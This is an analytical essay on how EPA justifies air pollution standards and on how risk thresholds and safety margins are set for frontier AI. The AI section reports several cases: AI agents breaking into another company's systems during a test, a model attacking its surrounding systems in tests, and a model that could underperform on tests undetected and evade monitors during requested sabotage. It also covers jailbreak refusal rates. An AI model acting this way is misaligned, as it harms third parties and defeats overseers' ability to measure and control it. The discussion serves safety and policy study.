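For ozone, the challengers repeated many of the criticisms that Williams had made in 1999, and Tatel conceded that they had "some force". But EPA could give weight to CASAC's views. Ten members of the CASAC panel had expressed a view on the level. Eight wanted 80 ppb or higher, and the other two accepted the whole range from 70 to 90 and called the choice a matter of policy. EPA had also estimated that about 40 to 65 percent more children who are active outdoors would lose lung function and feel pain on breathing in under a standard of 90 than under a standard of 80.

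The judges were most convinced by the lack of chamber experiments below 80 ppb, which made the more serious effects at lower concentrations less certain. They held that EPA could reasonably find enough evidence for a standard below 90 ppb but not yet for one below 80 ppb. In 1999 the majority had rejected growing uncertainty as a reason for choosing a particular level, because it could justify almost any level. In 2002 all three judges accepted it because they asked only whether EPA had a good reason to prefer 80 ppb to the alternatives it had considered.

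### The doctrine since 2025

The Supreme Court considered the nondelegation doctrine again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The case concerned the money telecommunications companies must pay to subsidise services for poor and rural customers, among others. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to raise a "sufficient" amount but had not set a maximum. The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, kept the intelligible-principle test and refused to require a numerical limit. She read "sufficient" as both a minimum and a maximum, much as Scalia had read "requisite". Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Thomas and Justice Samuel Alito.

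The challengers to the 2024 particle standard have preserved the delegation argument, but they don't raise it in the questions they want the Supreme Court to decide. To win on it, they would probably need five justices to adopt a stricter test than the one the Court applied in 2025. Under such a test, section 109(b)(1) would be easiest to attack for pollutants like ozone and fine particles, because EPA has to decide for itself how much harm from them to allow.

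## Explaining the choice well enough to survive review

Since the Supreme Court upheld section 109(b)(1) in 2001, anyone who thinks EPA has picked the wrong level has had to attack the agency's reasons. Oren (1999) had already argued that the D.C. Circuit's 1999 ruling was really a finding that EPA had acted arbitrarily, because it had not explained its standards well enough. Judges applying arbitrary-and-capricious review have since upheld most of the levels EPA has chosen for ozone and fine particles, but EPA has lost often enough that its failures show what an explanation has to contain.

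### What the judges check

In *Kentucky*, the D.C. Circuit applied the test from *State Farm*, a 1983 Supreme Court decision about car safety rules. Under that test, a rule is arbitrary if the agency relied on a factor Congress had ruled out, ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence, or reached a result too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of opinion. For an air standard, cost is a forbidden factor, and the health of children and people with asthma is an important part of the problem. The challengers in *Kentucky* alleged all four faults but did not prove any of them.

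In *Mississippi*, the D.C. Circuit held that the kind of reason EPA must give for departing from CASAC's advice depends on what the two disagree about. If EPA disagrees with CASAC about the science, it must give a scientific reason, and judges will look for support in the record. If EPA accepts the science but wants a different degree of protection, it can give a policy reason, which judges can't check against the record in the same way.

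An agency has to defend its decision with the reasons it gave at the time. The Supreme Court set this rule in *Chenery* (1943), and it stops government lawyers from adding better reasons after someone sues. The D.C. Circuit has sometimes applied the rule leniently, as in 2002, when the judges searched the record themselves for an explanation of the daily particle standard.

EPA doesn't have to explain the biological mechanism by which a pollutant causes harm. Businesses argued in the 1997 litigation that the agency couldn't limit fine particles without showing how they damage cells and organs. The D.C. Circuit (1999) rejected this because an agency that had to wait for a known mechanism couldn't act when it first noticed people falling ill in polluted places. EPA needed only "reasonable extrapolations from some reliable evidence".

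### What *Loper Bright* changed

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court abandoned the *Chevron* rule of deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so judges now decide for themselves what the law means. This could have threatened the air standards, because "adequate margin of safety" is a very vague phrase. But the Court added that Congress may leave a choice to an agency, and that judges must then respect the grant of power and check that the agency stays within it.

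In *Kentucky*, Ginsburg applied both halves of the decision. The panel decided independently whether EPA could revise a standard without a thorough review, because that question was about the meaning of the Act. EPA had changed sides by then, and the judges gave its new reading no special weight. The panel reviewed only Regan's reasons for setting the level at 9, because Congress had left the level to "the judgment of the Administrator".

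Challengers now have more to gain from presenting a dispute about EPA's judgment as one about the statute's meaning. In *Murray*, for example, the judges let EPA decide that a standard was protective even though 18,000 children might repeatedly breathe harmful amounts of ozone. A challenger today could argue that no margin is "adequate" if it leaves that many children exposed, and that judges should define the word. The argument would probably fail, because Congress put "adequate" and "judgment of the Administrator" in the same sentence.

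### Asthma and bursts of sulfur dioxide

Power stations and factories sometimes release short bursts of sulfur dioxide. Five minutes of exposure to 0.50 parts per million or more can tighten the airways of people with asthma who are breathing hard, for example after climbing several flights of stairs. Health groups asked for a five-minute limit of 0.60 parts per million, but the Administrator, Carol Browner, refused in 1996.

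Browner's own findings seemed to support the health groups. At 0.60 parts per million, at least a quarter of people with mild to moderate asthma reacted well beyond their normal daily variation, severely enough that they might stop what they were doing, use an inhaler or see a doctor. EPA's studies suggested that 68,000 to 166,000 people with asthma were exposed to such a burst each year while breathing hard, so as many as 41,500 might react. Later industry studies pointed to a lower number. Browner didn't decide whether a single reaction was adverse, but she agreed that repeated ones mattered for public health. She then concluded that the bursts were "localized, infrequent and site-specific" and didn't warrant a national standard.

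Tatel (1998), in *American Lung Association v. Environmental Protection Agency*, sent Browner's decision back because she had not explained how her findings led to her conclusion. He pointed out that all pollution is local in some sense and that at least six communities had repeated bursts above 0.60. He accepted that Browner might be entitled to decide that 41,500 people were too few to justify a national rule, or that a dozen exposures a year were no cause for medical concern. But she had to state the test she was applying so that the judges could review it.

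Tatel left open whether EPA may decline to protect an identifiable group from a known adverse effect. He noted that the agency's authority under earlier cases to guard against unproven harms didn't imply that it could tolerate proven ones. For pollutants with no threshold, later panels have said only that the Act doesn't require zero risk, so the Administrator still has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

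In 2010, twelve years after the 1998 ruling, EPA set a one-hour standard of 75 parts per billion, which the D.C. Circuit upheld in 2012. In the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court decision leaves EPA air safeguard in place*, the groups that had sued in the 1990s described their later success as building on the 1998 ruling. The new standard limits five-minute bursts only indirectly. Five minutes at 0.60 parts per million followed by 55 minutes of clean air averages 50 parts per billion, which is within the limit.

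### One indicator, two explanations

Coarse particles are between 2.5 and 10 micrometres across and come mostly from crushing, grinding and blown dust. When EPA introduced its PM2.5 standard in 1997, it kept PM10 as its measure of coarse particles, although PM10 also includes fine ones. Under the annual PM10 limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre, a place with 15 micrograms of fine particles could have 35 of coarse ones, while a place with only 5 of fine particles could have 45.

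EPA had found that coarse and fine particles were separate dangers, so it needed a reason for letting the permitted amount of one depend on the amount of the other. The D.C. Circuit called this choice arbitrary in 1999. EPA had argued that the health studies used PM10, that the two standards would work together, and that it already had PM10 monitors across the country. The judges thought the first two arguments did not address the problem. The third was about convenience, which, like cost, is not relevant to health.

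EPA's new coarse-particle limits lapsed, and its 1987 limits stayed in force. In 2006 the agency proposed to measure coarse particles alone and to exempt air in which rural dust predominated. Nearly everyone who commented on the exemption opposed it. EPA dropped it and went back to PM10, which counts fine and coarse particles together, this time giving a health reason. Its evidence of harm came from coarse particles in cities, where there are also more fine particles. A PM10 limit therefore allows fewer coarse particles in cities, where EPA thought them most dangerous. Farm groups sued and lost in the D.C. Circuit in *American Farm Bureau Federation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2009).

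The indicator had the same effect in 2006 as in 1997, but EPA now justified it by the feature that had earlier led to its rejection. The second explanation was an improvement, though it is easy to suspect that EPA chose it to suit the monitors it already owned. Critics can test its claim about the health effects of city dust against new studies.

### The annual particle standard of 15

EPA was less successful with fine particles in the same case. In 2006 it tightened the daily standard from 65 to 35 micrograms but kept the annual standard at 15. CASAC and several medical groups had urged it to lower the annual standard to between 12 and 14.

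The D.C. Circuit found two gaps in EPA's explanation. The agency hadn't shown why an annual standard of 15 was enough to protect people from the risks of short exposures, and it hadn't dealt properly with evidence that long exposure causes illness as well as death. The second gap was most serious for vulnerable groups such as children.

EPA relied on the stricter daily standard to deal with short exposures, but a daily limit mainly affects the worst days. As an invented example, suppose that harm rises in proportion to each day's pollution, and that a town has 20 days a year at 45 micrograms and 345 at 13. Its annual average is just under 15. Bringing the 20 bad days down to 35 removes less than 4 percent of the town's total exposure. Lowering the annual average by one microgram removes almost 7 percent, because it affects every day. EPA could have argued that the bad days do disproportionate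 harm, but it needed to make that case.

The judges left the standard of 15 in force while EPA reconsidered it, because cancelling it would have removed the protection it provided. EPA lowered it to 12 at the end of 2012, almost four years after the ruling.

### Protecting plants from ozone

Secondary standards have caused EPA more trouble than primary ones. EPA often makes the two identical, although people and plants respond to pollution differently. Ozone injures plants gradually over a growing season, so EPA's scientists and all but one member of CASAC's ozone panel wanted a standard based on total seasonal exposure, measured in ppm-hours. Ten hours at 0.1 parts per million equal 1 ppm-hour, before any extra weight for high readings. The staff suggested a limit between 7 and 21 ppm-hours, and CASAC advised going no higher than 15.

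In 2008 EPA kept the eight-hour form and set the secondary standard at 75 ppb, the same as the primary standard. It justified this by comparing 75 ppb with a seasonal limit of 21 ppm-hours, the weakest on the staff's list. Almost no county would have met the 75 ppb standard but failed the seasonal limit, so EPA concluded that a seasonal standard would add nothing.

In *Mississippi*, the D.C. Circuit sent this back because EPA had never said that plants would be safe at 21. Showing that two standards give similar protection doesn't show that either gives enough. EPA had made the same mistake when it set a particle standard to protect visibility, comparing it with one of the few alternatives that would have been less protective. Two-thirds of the range CASAC had recommended would have protected visibility substantially better. EPA didn't yet have the court's visibility ruling when it issued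 the ozone rule, because the ruling came a year later.

In 2015 EPA did set a target of 17 ppm-hours, averaged over three years, and decided that an eight-hour standard of 70 ppb would achieve it. In *Murray*, the court found two more gaps in EPA's explanation. CASAC had warned that a three-year average hides bad seasons, so EPA would need a lower number if it used one. For example, seasons of 10, 10 and 30 ppm-hours average less than 17, although plants in the third year get nearly twice the target. EPA used the average without lowering the number or adequately explaining why it didn't need to. It also failed to justify not setting a target for visible damage to leaves. In 2020 the agency kept 70 ppb and wrote a longer explanation.

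Except in the coarse-particle indicator case, EPA lost these disputes to people who wanted more protection. This is partly because the Act requires a margin of safety. An Administrator who tightens a standard on uncertain evidence can cite that requirement, while one who refuses has to explain why the margin is already large enough.

### A checklist

An official drafting an air standard, or a judge reading one, could work through these questions:

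1. Does the Administrator say what harm will remain and why it is acceptable? EPA may do this in words, but "infrequent" is not an answer if thousands of people will fall ill.
2. Which part of the standard protects each sensitive group from each kind of exposure and illness in the record?
3. Is there a health reason for the indicator, the averaging time and the form, as well as for the level?
4. Did EPA decide how much protection it wanted before comparing possible standards? Did it compare the whole range its advisers recommended, or only the end that suited it?
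5. Did EPA demand equally good evidence on both sides? In 1999 the D.C. Circuit criticised it for ignoring the possible benefits of ozone because they were hard to quantify, when it had acted on harms that it couldn't quantify either.
6. Where EPA rejects CASAC's advice, is the dispute about science or policy, and does the reply address that dispute?
7. If an earlier Administrator chose differently, what has changed: the studies, or the weight EPA gives them?
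8. Do the published reasons still support the standard if a reader crosses out everything about cost, attainability and convenience?

In practice, a judge considers only the objections that someone brings to court. During the rulemaking that led to *Kentucky*, industry groups complained that EPA had left out relevant studies. They dropped the complaint when they sued, so the D.C. Circuit never decided whether EPA had chosen its studies fairly. That question is significant when a single study can determine the standard.

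### Does the explanation hide the real choice?

An agency that learns this checklist may get better at explaining its standards without getting better at choosing them. The law professors Cary Coglianese and Gary Marchant raised a similar concern about the 1997 standards in *Shifting Sands* (2004). They argued that science can show what happens to people at 80 ppb and at 70, but not how much of it society should tolerate. By presenting its standards as the product of science, EPA drew attention away from policy choices that it never defended. In their plainest example, EPA claimed to be protecting public health while setting standards that would still allow hundreds or even thousands of deaths a year.

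They also accused EPA of giving inconsistent reasons from one standard to the next. Browner's decisions fit that description. In 1996 she did not consider it a national problem that bursts of sulfur dioxide might make tens of thousands of people with asthma use an inhaler or stop what they were doing. A year later she tightened the ozone standard, partly to spare children pain when they breathed in and a temporary loss of lung function. The difference may be justified, since ozone covers whole regions while sulfur dioxide bursts occur near particular plants. But she hadn't said how many people, or how serious an effect, would justify a national standard.

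The D.C. Circuit listed Marchant in 1999 among the lawyers on the industry briefs against these standards. His involvement is a reason to read his examples carefully, but anyone can check them against the explanations EPA published.

EPA's defenders can answer that Congress asked for judgment rather than a formula. The agency has chamber experiments for ozone, death records for fine particles and blood tests for lead, and a rule that suited one kind of evidence could produce absurd results with another. Tatel's 1999 dissent took roughly this view, and the D.C. Circuit has since adopted it. In *Mississippi*, health groups complained that EPA had dismissed statistically weak results for ozone despite relying on such results in the past. The court replied that the question was whether EPA had a rational explanation for how it treated the evidence this time, not what it had done before.

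The judges therefore require consistency within a decision much more strictly than consistency between decisions. EPA may not dismiss evidence of ozone's benefits because of a weakness it accepts in evidence of harm, but it may ask for stronger evidence than it did in the last review if it explains why. The agency can use this freedom to learn from its mistakes, though an Administrator could also use it to change the burden of proof to suit the result she wants.

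The complaint that EPA hides policy behind science has lost some force since 2004. When EPA chose 75 ppb for ozone in 2008, it openly called the choice "a public health policy judgment". In the following review, CASAC also labelled part of its advice as policy. This candour is welcome, but it doesn't make EPA's choices easier to challenge. Judges defer most readily to policy judgments, so an Administrator may be safer in court admitting that science didn't settle the matter than claiming it did.

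The two most recent decisions on fine particles are a fair test of the critics' view. Wheeler and Regan reached opposite conclusions, and each could cite a substantial record. Wheeler's decision is probably weaker on the fourth question in the checklist, because his average of averages gave little weight to the studies that found harm in cleaner air. EPA's comparison with 21 ppm-hours had a similar flaw. But Wheeler explained his choice, and some CASAC members shared his doubts. If the same panel had heard both cases, it might well have upheld both standards, although one allows a third more pollution than the other.

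## How limits and safety margins are set for advanced AI

No government has set a numerical safety limit for developers of advanced AI comparable to the limits of 70 ppb for ozone or 9 micrograms per cubic meter for fine particles. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier models. Regulators worry that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, or that it could escape its developer's control.

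The law mostly leaves AI companies to decide when the danger is too great. They usually rely on capability thresholds, which specify what a model must be able to do before it needs stronger safeguards. A risk threshold would instead specify how probable or severe a harm may be before a company has to withhold a model.

### Europe's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". These are currently models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations), according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). This threshold determines which models the duties cover and does not set an acceptable level of risk. Developers can meet the duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the experts who led its drafting describe as voluntary in a statement on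 artificialintelligenceact.eu.

Developers who sign the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) commit to writing risk acceptance criteria. For each major risk, they must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. A developer might place a model that can explain published laboratory methods in one tier, and a model that can guide a beginner through making a pathogen in the next. The developer must then explain which tiers it will accept and why. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer can't go ahead until it has reduced the risk.

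The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for three uncertainties. The model may become more capable after testing, for instance when users connect it to better tools. The tests may have missed something it can already do. People, or the model itself, may find ways around the safeguards. The margin must be "appropriate" to the risk, but the Code doesn't specify its size.

Suppose a developer considers a model too dangerous to release if it scores 80 percent on a test of hacking skill. Suppose also that outside users have raised the scores of earlier models by up to 15 points, so the developer sets its limit at 65 instead. The 15-point margin has a sound basis in experience, but the developer chose the 80 percent threshold it is subtracted from. If a model is already dangerous at 60, the margin is too small to prevent its release.

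CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers decide for themselves how much risk to accept, but must do so in advance. This stops a company from relaxing its criteria when a finished model fails them, though the company can still choose lax criteria at the start.

The Code partly makes up for this with a rule about methods. Signatories recognise that they will often have to assess and reduce risk using methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out. Safeguards should therefore improve as the industry learns, although the best available ones may still not be good enough.

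### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

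Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework that explains the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The amended act drops that ban and largely follows California's law, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

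Neither state fixes an acceptable level of risk. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion define how bad an outcome must be to count, but not whether a developer may take a 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing it. A court could eventually decide what makes a risk "material". Until then, a company that publishes a lax threshold and keeps to it would apparently comply.

### Capability thresholds at OpenAI

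OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that killed 200 people would meet California's definition of a catastrophe but not OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The company sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas.

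| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives beginners meaningful help, beyond what tools from 2021 offered, in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out all the engineering for a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of important security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and executes new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
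| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace |

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before the company releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it also requires them during development, because a model could do damage inside the company or be stolen. OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

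Those safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. The framework gives no probability at which the remaining risk becomes acceptable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, calls the commitment weak because the framework doesn't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

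OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, find that overall risk did not meaningfully increase, and stay more protective than the competitor. The reasoning is that holding back one model achieves less when the same capability is available elsewhere, but the rule also lets the least careful company influence how much protection the others provide.

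### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is the point where such help doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). On November 9, 2026, the company wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The next day, it told investors it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

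The two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other about the direction of the company's research. Safeguards take months to build, so acting on a forecast adds a margin of time. Anthropic has reason to want that margin, because it admitted in an earlier filing, described in UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, that it had not always recognised a sharp acceleration promptly and might fail to do so again.

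An early warning is useful only if the company acts on it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's charge that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy abandoned the company's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally when it can't give enough assurance about risk. If Calvin is right, reaching a threshold no longer guarantees a pause.

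Anthropic does set measurable goals for some of its safety work. One was to build an in-house method for finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October 2026. The goal sets a standard for how thoroughly Anthropic searches for weaknesses, but not for how much risk it will accept from those it misses.

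Google DeepMind (2025) calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. It runs early-warning tests and applies some safeguards before a model reaches one of these levels, which provides a margin. It also explicitly decides whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas.

### Deciding that GPT-6 Astra was Critical

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It based this on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools without waiting for a firmer result, and it paused any internal work on the model that didn't yet meet the new security requirements.

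OpenAI concluded on September 1 that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. The table shows the main evidence, most of it from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol is an earlier OpenAI model.

| Test | Result | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into attacks | Astra scored 100% | Astra may have learned about the flaws in training |
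| The same test with 20 newer flaws | Astra succeeded far more often than Sol and found two unknown flaws | One type of software |
| Attack on a widely used browser | Astra took control in 29 hours, then adapted the attack to the official release in 12 more | The first version lacked some normal protections |
| Attack on a hardened operating system | Astra gained full control from an ordinary user account within 12 hours | It started with an account on the machine |
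| FrontierCyber, run by the security company Irregular | Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34 | No successful attack on a fully hardened target, and none of the seven hardest challenges solved |

The ExploitBench score is the least informative result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then exploited a different published flaw from memory. The browser and operating system tests are much stronger evidence, because the flaws were unknown and the supervising experts weren't allowed to give Astra any ideas.

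Even so, the Critical definition requires success against "many" hardened critical systems, or new kinds of attack on hardened targets. OpenAI described two successful attacks in its own expert tests, and Irregular saw none on fully hardened targets. OpenAI could have used these results to justify rating Astra only High. It instead treats its tests as a lower bound, because better tools or more time might reveal further abilities, and on that view the Critical label was reasonable.

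OpenAI's biological tests use more numbers but require almost as much judgment. On a multiple-choice test about making biological threats, Astra answered 63 percent of the questions correctly, below the 80 percent that OpenAI treats as a warning sign. But Astra had refused to answer many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted those refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90 percent. This was part of the reason the company treated Astra as High in biology. This scoring method adds caution at the measurement stage.

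The threshold for the Critical level in biology was harder to set. In one test, models predict how well altered virus shells will package genetic material, with 1 as a perfect score. OpenAI provisionally set the warning level at 0.6 on expert advice, and Astra scored 0.528. For three new tests, OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts and acknowledged that setting a warning level was difficult. Astra scored below the warning level on all four tests, so OpenAI kept it at High. OpenAI didn't explain why 0.6 marks the danger point better than 0.5, which Astra would have exceeded.

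### From Critical to release in two days

OpenAI had slowed its work before it settled on the Critical label. Its agents had recently broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test that didn't involve Astra. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. It had also expanded its automated monitoring, which uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. If a monitor reports a likely serious breach, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

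The large training run resumed on August 28. Smaller-scale work on Astra had continued under stricter controls, although the framework calls for a halt until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards. OpenAI can argue that its new controls were those safeguards. But in the framework, it had also promised an update before any model reached the Critical level, and on August 18 it still described that update as future work. OpenAI was therefore still deciding which safeguards were adequate while developing the model that needed them.

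OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that safeguards must cover both criminals using the model and the model taking harmful actions on its own. To address criminal use, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests. In tests with prompts designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for Sol. To test whether models would take harmful actions on their own, OpenAI gave them very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding computer systems instead. Without its normal safeguards, Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did.

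These results show improvement, but the refusal rate alone is of little use for estimating the chance of a successful attack on a power grid. If each trick had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, someone who tried ten would have a 59 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, however, and OpenAI has other defences, including automated filters, account bans and limits on who can use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

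The extra safeguards might also mistakenly interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3, after its leadership judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, disclosed that Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught when testers told it to. Astra could also sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to commit sabotage. OpenAI stressed that Astra had mostly done these things on instruction. The finding still matters for safety margins because a model that deliberately hid its abilities would appear further from a threshold than it was.

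### Setting a limit on probability

Capability thresholds determine when a company should add safeguards, but not how good the safeguards must be. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, proposed filling this gap with limits on risk itself, as other industries do. They observed that AI companies defined their thresholds by capability and didn't appear to use risk thresholds. OpenAI's current framework still fits that description.

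Aviation and nuclear power offer possible examples for setting AI risk limits. Under American guidance for large aircraft, a catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once per billion flight hours. US nuclear regulators use a benchmark of less than one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. An AI developer could, for example, limit the chance that its model contributes to a catastrophe, as California defines it, to 1 in 10,000 per year.

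Engineers estimate how often an aircraft will fail by measuring how often each part fails and combining the results, because testing a whole aircraft for a billion hours is impractical. If two independent control systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The method works because engineers have good data on parts and can check whether one fault might disable both systems.

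AI developers have much less evidence to work with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that between 10 and 1,000 capable people try to misuse a model each year. Each has between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 100 chance of getting past the safeguards, and each who does has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 10 chance of causing a catastrophe. Multiplying the low figures gives one catastrophe in a million years, and multiplying the high figures gives one every year. A limit of one catastrophe in 10,000 years falls between these estimates, so they can't show whether a company meets it or misses it by a wide margin. It is also unsafe to treat the safeguards as independent, because an intelligent attacker looks for weaknesses that several of them share.

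Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to develop or release a model. A company would first decide how much risk it could accept, then work out which capabilities, with which safeguards, would exceed that level, and test for those capabilities. The risk estimates would be no more reliable, but outsiders could see and challenge the assumptions behind a threshold before a launch depended on it.

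In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train and test their models and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He is right that the probability isn't fixed, but regulators could still limit the risk that remains after a developer has taken precautions. A developer that took more precautions would find the limit easier to meet.

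A developer that chooses its own limit also stands to profit from releasing the model, while many of the people at risk have no say. Koessler and colleagues concluded that regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable.

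## Whether catastrophic AI risk poses the same problem

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends that governments decide how much AI risk is acceptable. If they did, they would start in much the same position as EPA. Nobody fears a catastrophe from the language models of 2019, but allowing nothing stronger would be like setting an air standard at zero. The danger becomes real at some higher level of capability, and nobody knows which. A government that lets companies keep building stronger models therefore accepts some chance of disaster, as EPA accepts some deaths when it sets a particle standard above zero, and both have to decide how much to tolerate.

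### What researchers have measured

EPA has a measured relation between exposure and death, although analysts disagree about its shape at low concentrations. An AI regulator has no measured relation between a model's capabilities and the likelihood of disaster. EPA extrapolates from harm at higher concentrations to risk at lower ones, but an AI regulator has to estimate the danger of stronger models from experience with weaker ones.

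Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts in AI, cybersecurity and risk analysis for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They concluded that a benchmark indicates whether a model has a capability, but not how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow. A model that does well on a hacking test contributes to a disaster only if someone wants to attack, finds a weak target and completes several more steps.

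Researchers estimate those steps by asking experts, as analysts in the nuclear power industry do. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has experts estimate each part of a scenario at five levels of AI capability. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), researchers found so few suitable experts that they used human experts for only one scenario, ransomware against smaller businesses, and had language models stand in for experts in the others. Jackson and colleagues see a risk of circularity in using AI systems to estimate the danger of AI systems.

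EPA also got widely different answers when it asked experts about ozone in the 1970s, but it could later turn to chamber experiments and death records. AI researchers can't yet move from expert opinion to data like these. Flood insurers can check a forecast against flood records, as Jackson and colleagues point out, but the catastrophes in AI risk models haven't happened.

The list of possible disasters is also incomplete. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody can list the events they apply to. A model of five scenarios leaves out the risk from a sixth, so Jackson and colleagues think many current methods give only a lower bound on the total. That isn't enough to set a safety limit, which needs an upper bound. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores the pathways to a civilisation-scale catastrophe but acknowledges that the scores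 provide "no calibrated mapping" to its probability.

### A tenfold margin that doesn't settle the matter

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the law limits the chance that any one model causes a catastrophe to 1 in 10,000 a year. The regulator adds a tenfold margin of safety, so a model passes only if its risk is 1 in 100,000 or less. Five competent teams assess a new model. Their estimates range from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100, each ten times the one before.

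| Estimate the regulator relies on | Risk per year | Meets the limit of 1 in 10,000? | Meets it with a tenfold margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 in 1,000,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Middle | 1 in 10,000 | Just | No |
| Average | About 1 in 450 | No | No |
| Highest | 1 in 100 | No | No |

The margin changes the result in only one row. It allows for a tenfold error, but the estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, so the regulator's choice of estimate matters far more. A regulator who relied on the middle estimate would need a hundredfold margin to allow for the most pessimistic team being right. Averaging the estimates doesn't avoid the problem, because the most pessimistic one accounts for nine-tenths of the average. Without it, the average falls to about 1 in 3,600.

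More evidence might bring the teams' estimates together, but slowly. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) favours Bayesian methods, which combine expert opinion with test results and revise the estimate as results arrive. Suppose one team puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 1 in 100, and another puts it at 1 in 1,000,000. If both then see a test result that they consider ten times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one, each team cuts its estimate roughly tenfold, and the two estimates still differ by a factor of about 10,000.

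*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises regulators to leave a margin of safety, and suggests comparing either the average result or the upper end of the confidence interval with the threshold. It recommends collecting a larger sample if the interval includes the threshold. This is good advice for an experiment that measures how much a model helps volunteers with a dangerous task, because more volunteers narrow the interval, but a larger sample doesn't help when teams disagree about assumptions that nobody can test.

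The paper also proposes a margin in capability. For models that anyone can download and modify, a regulator might set the limit halfway to the level of a human expert. Testers could check whether a model stays below that limit, but nobody knows how much the remaining gap reduces the risk.

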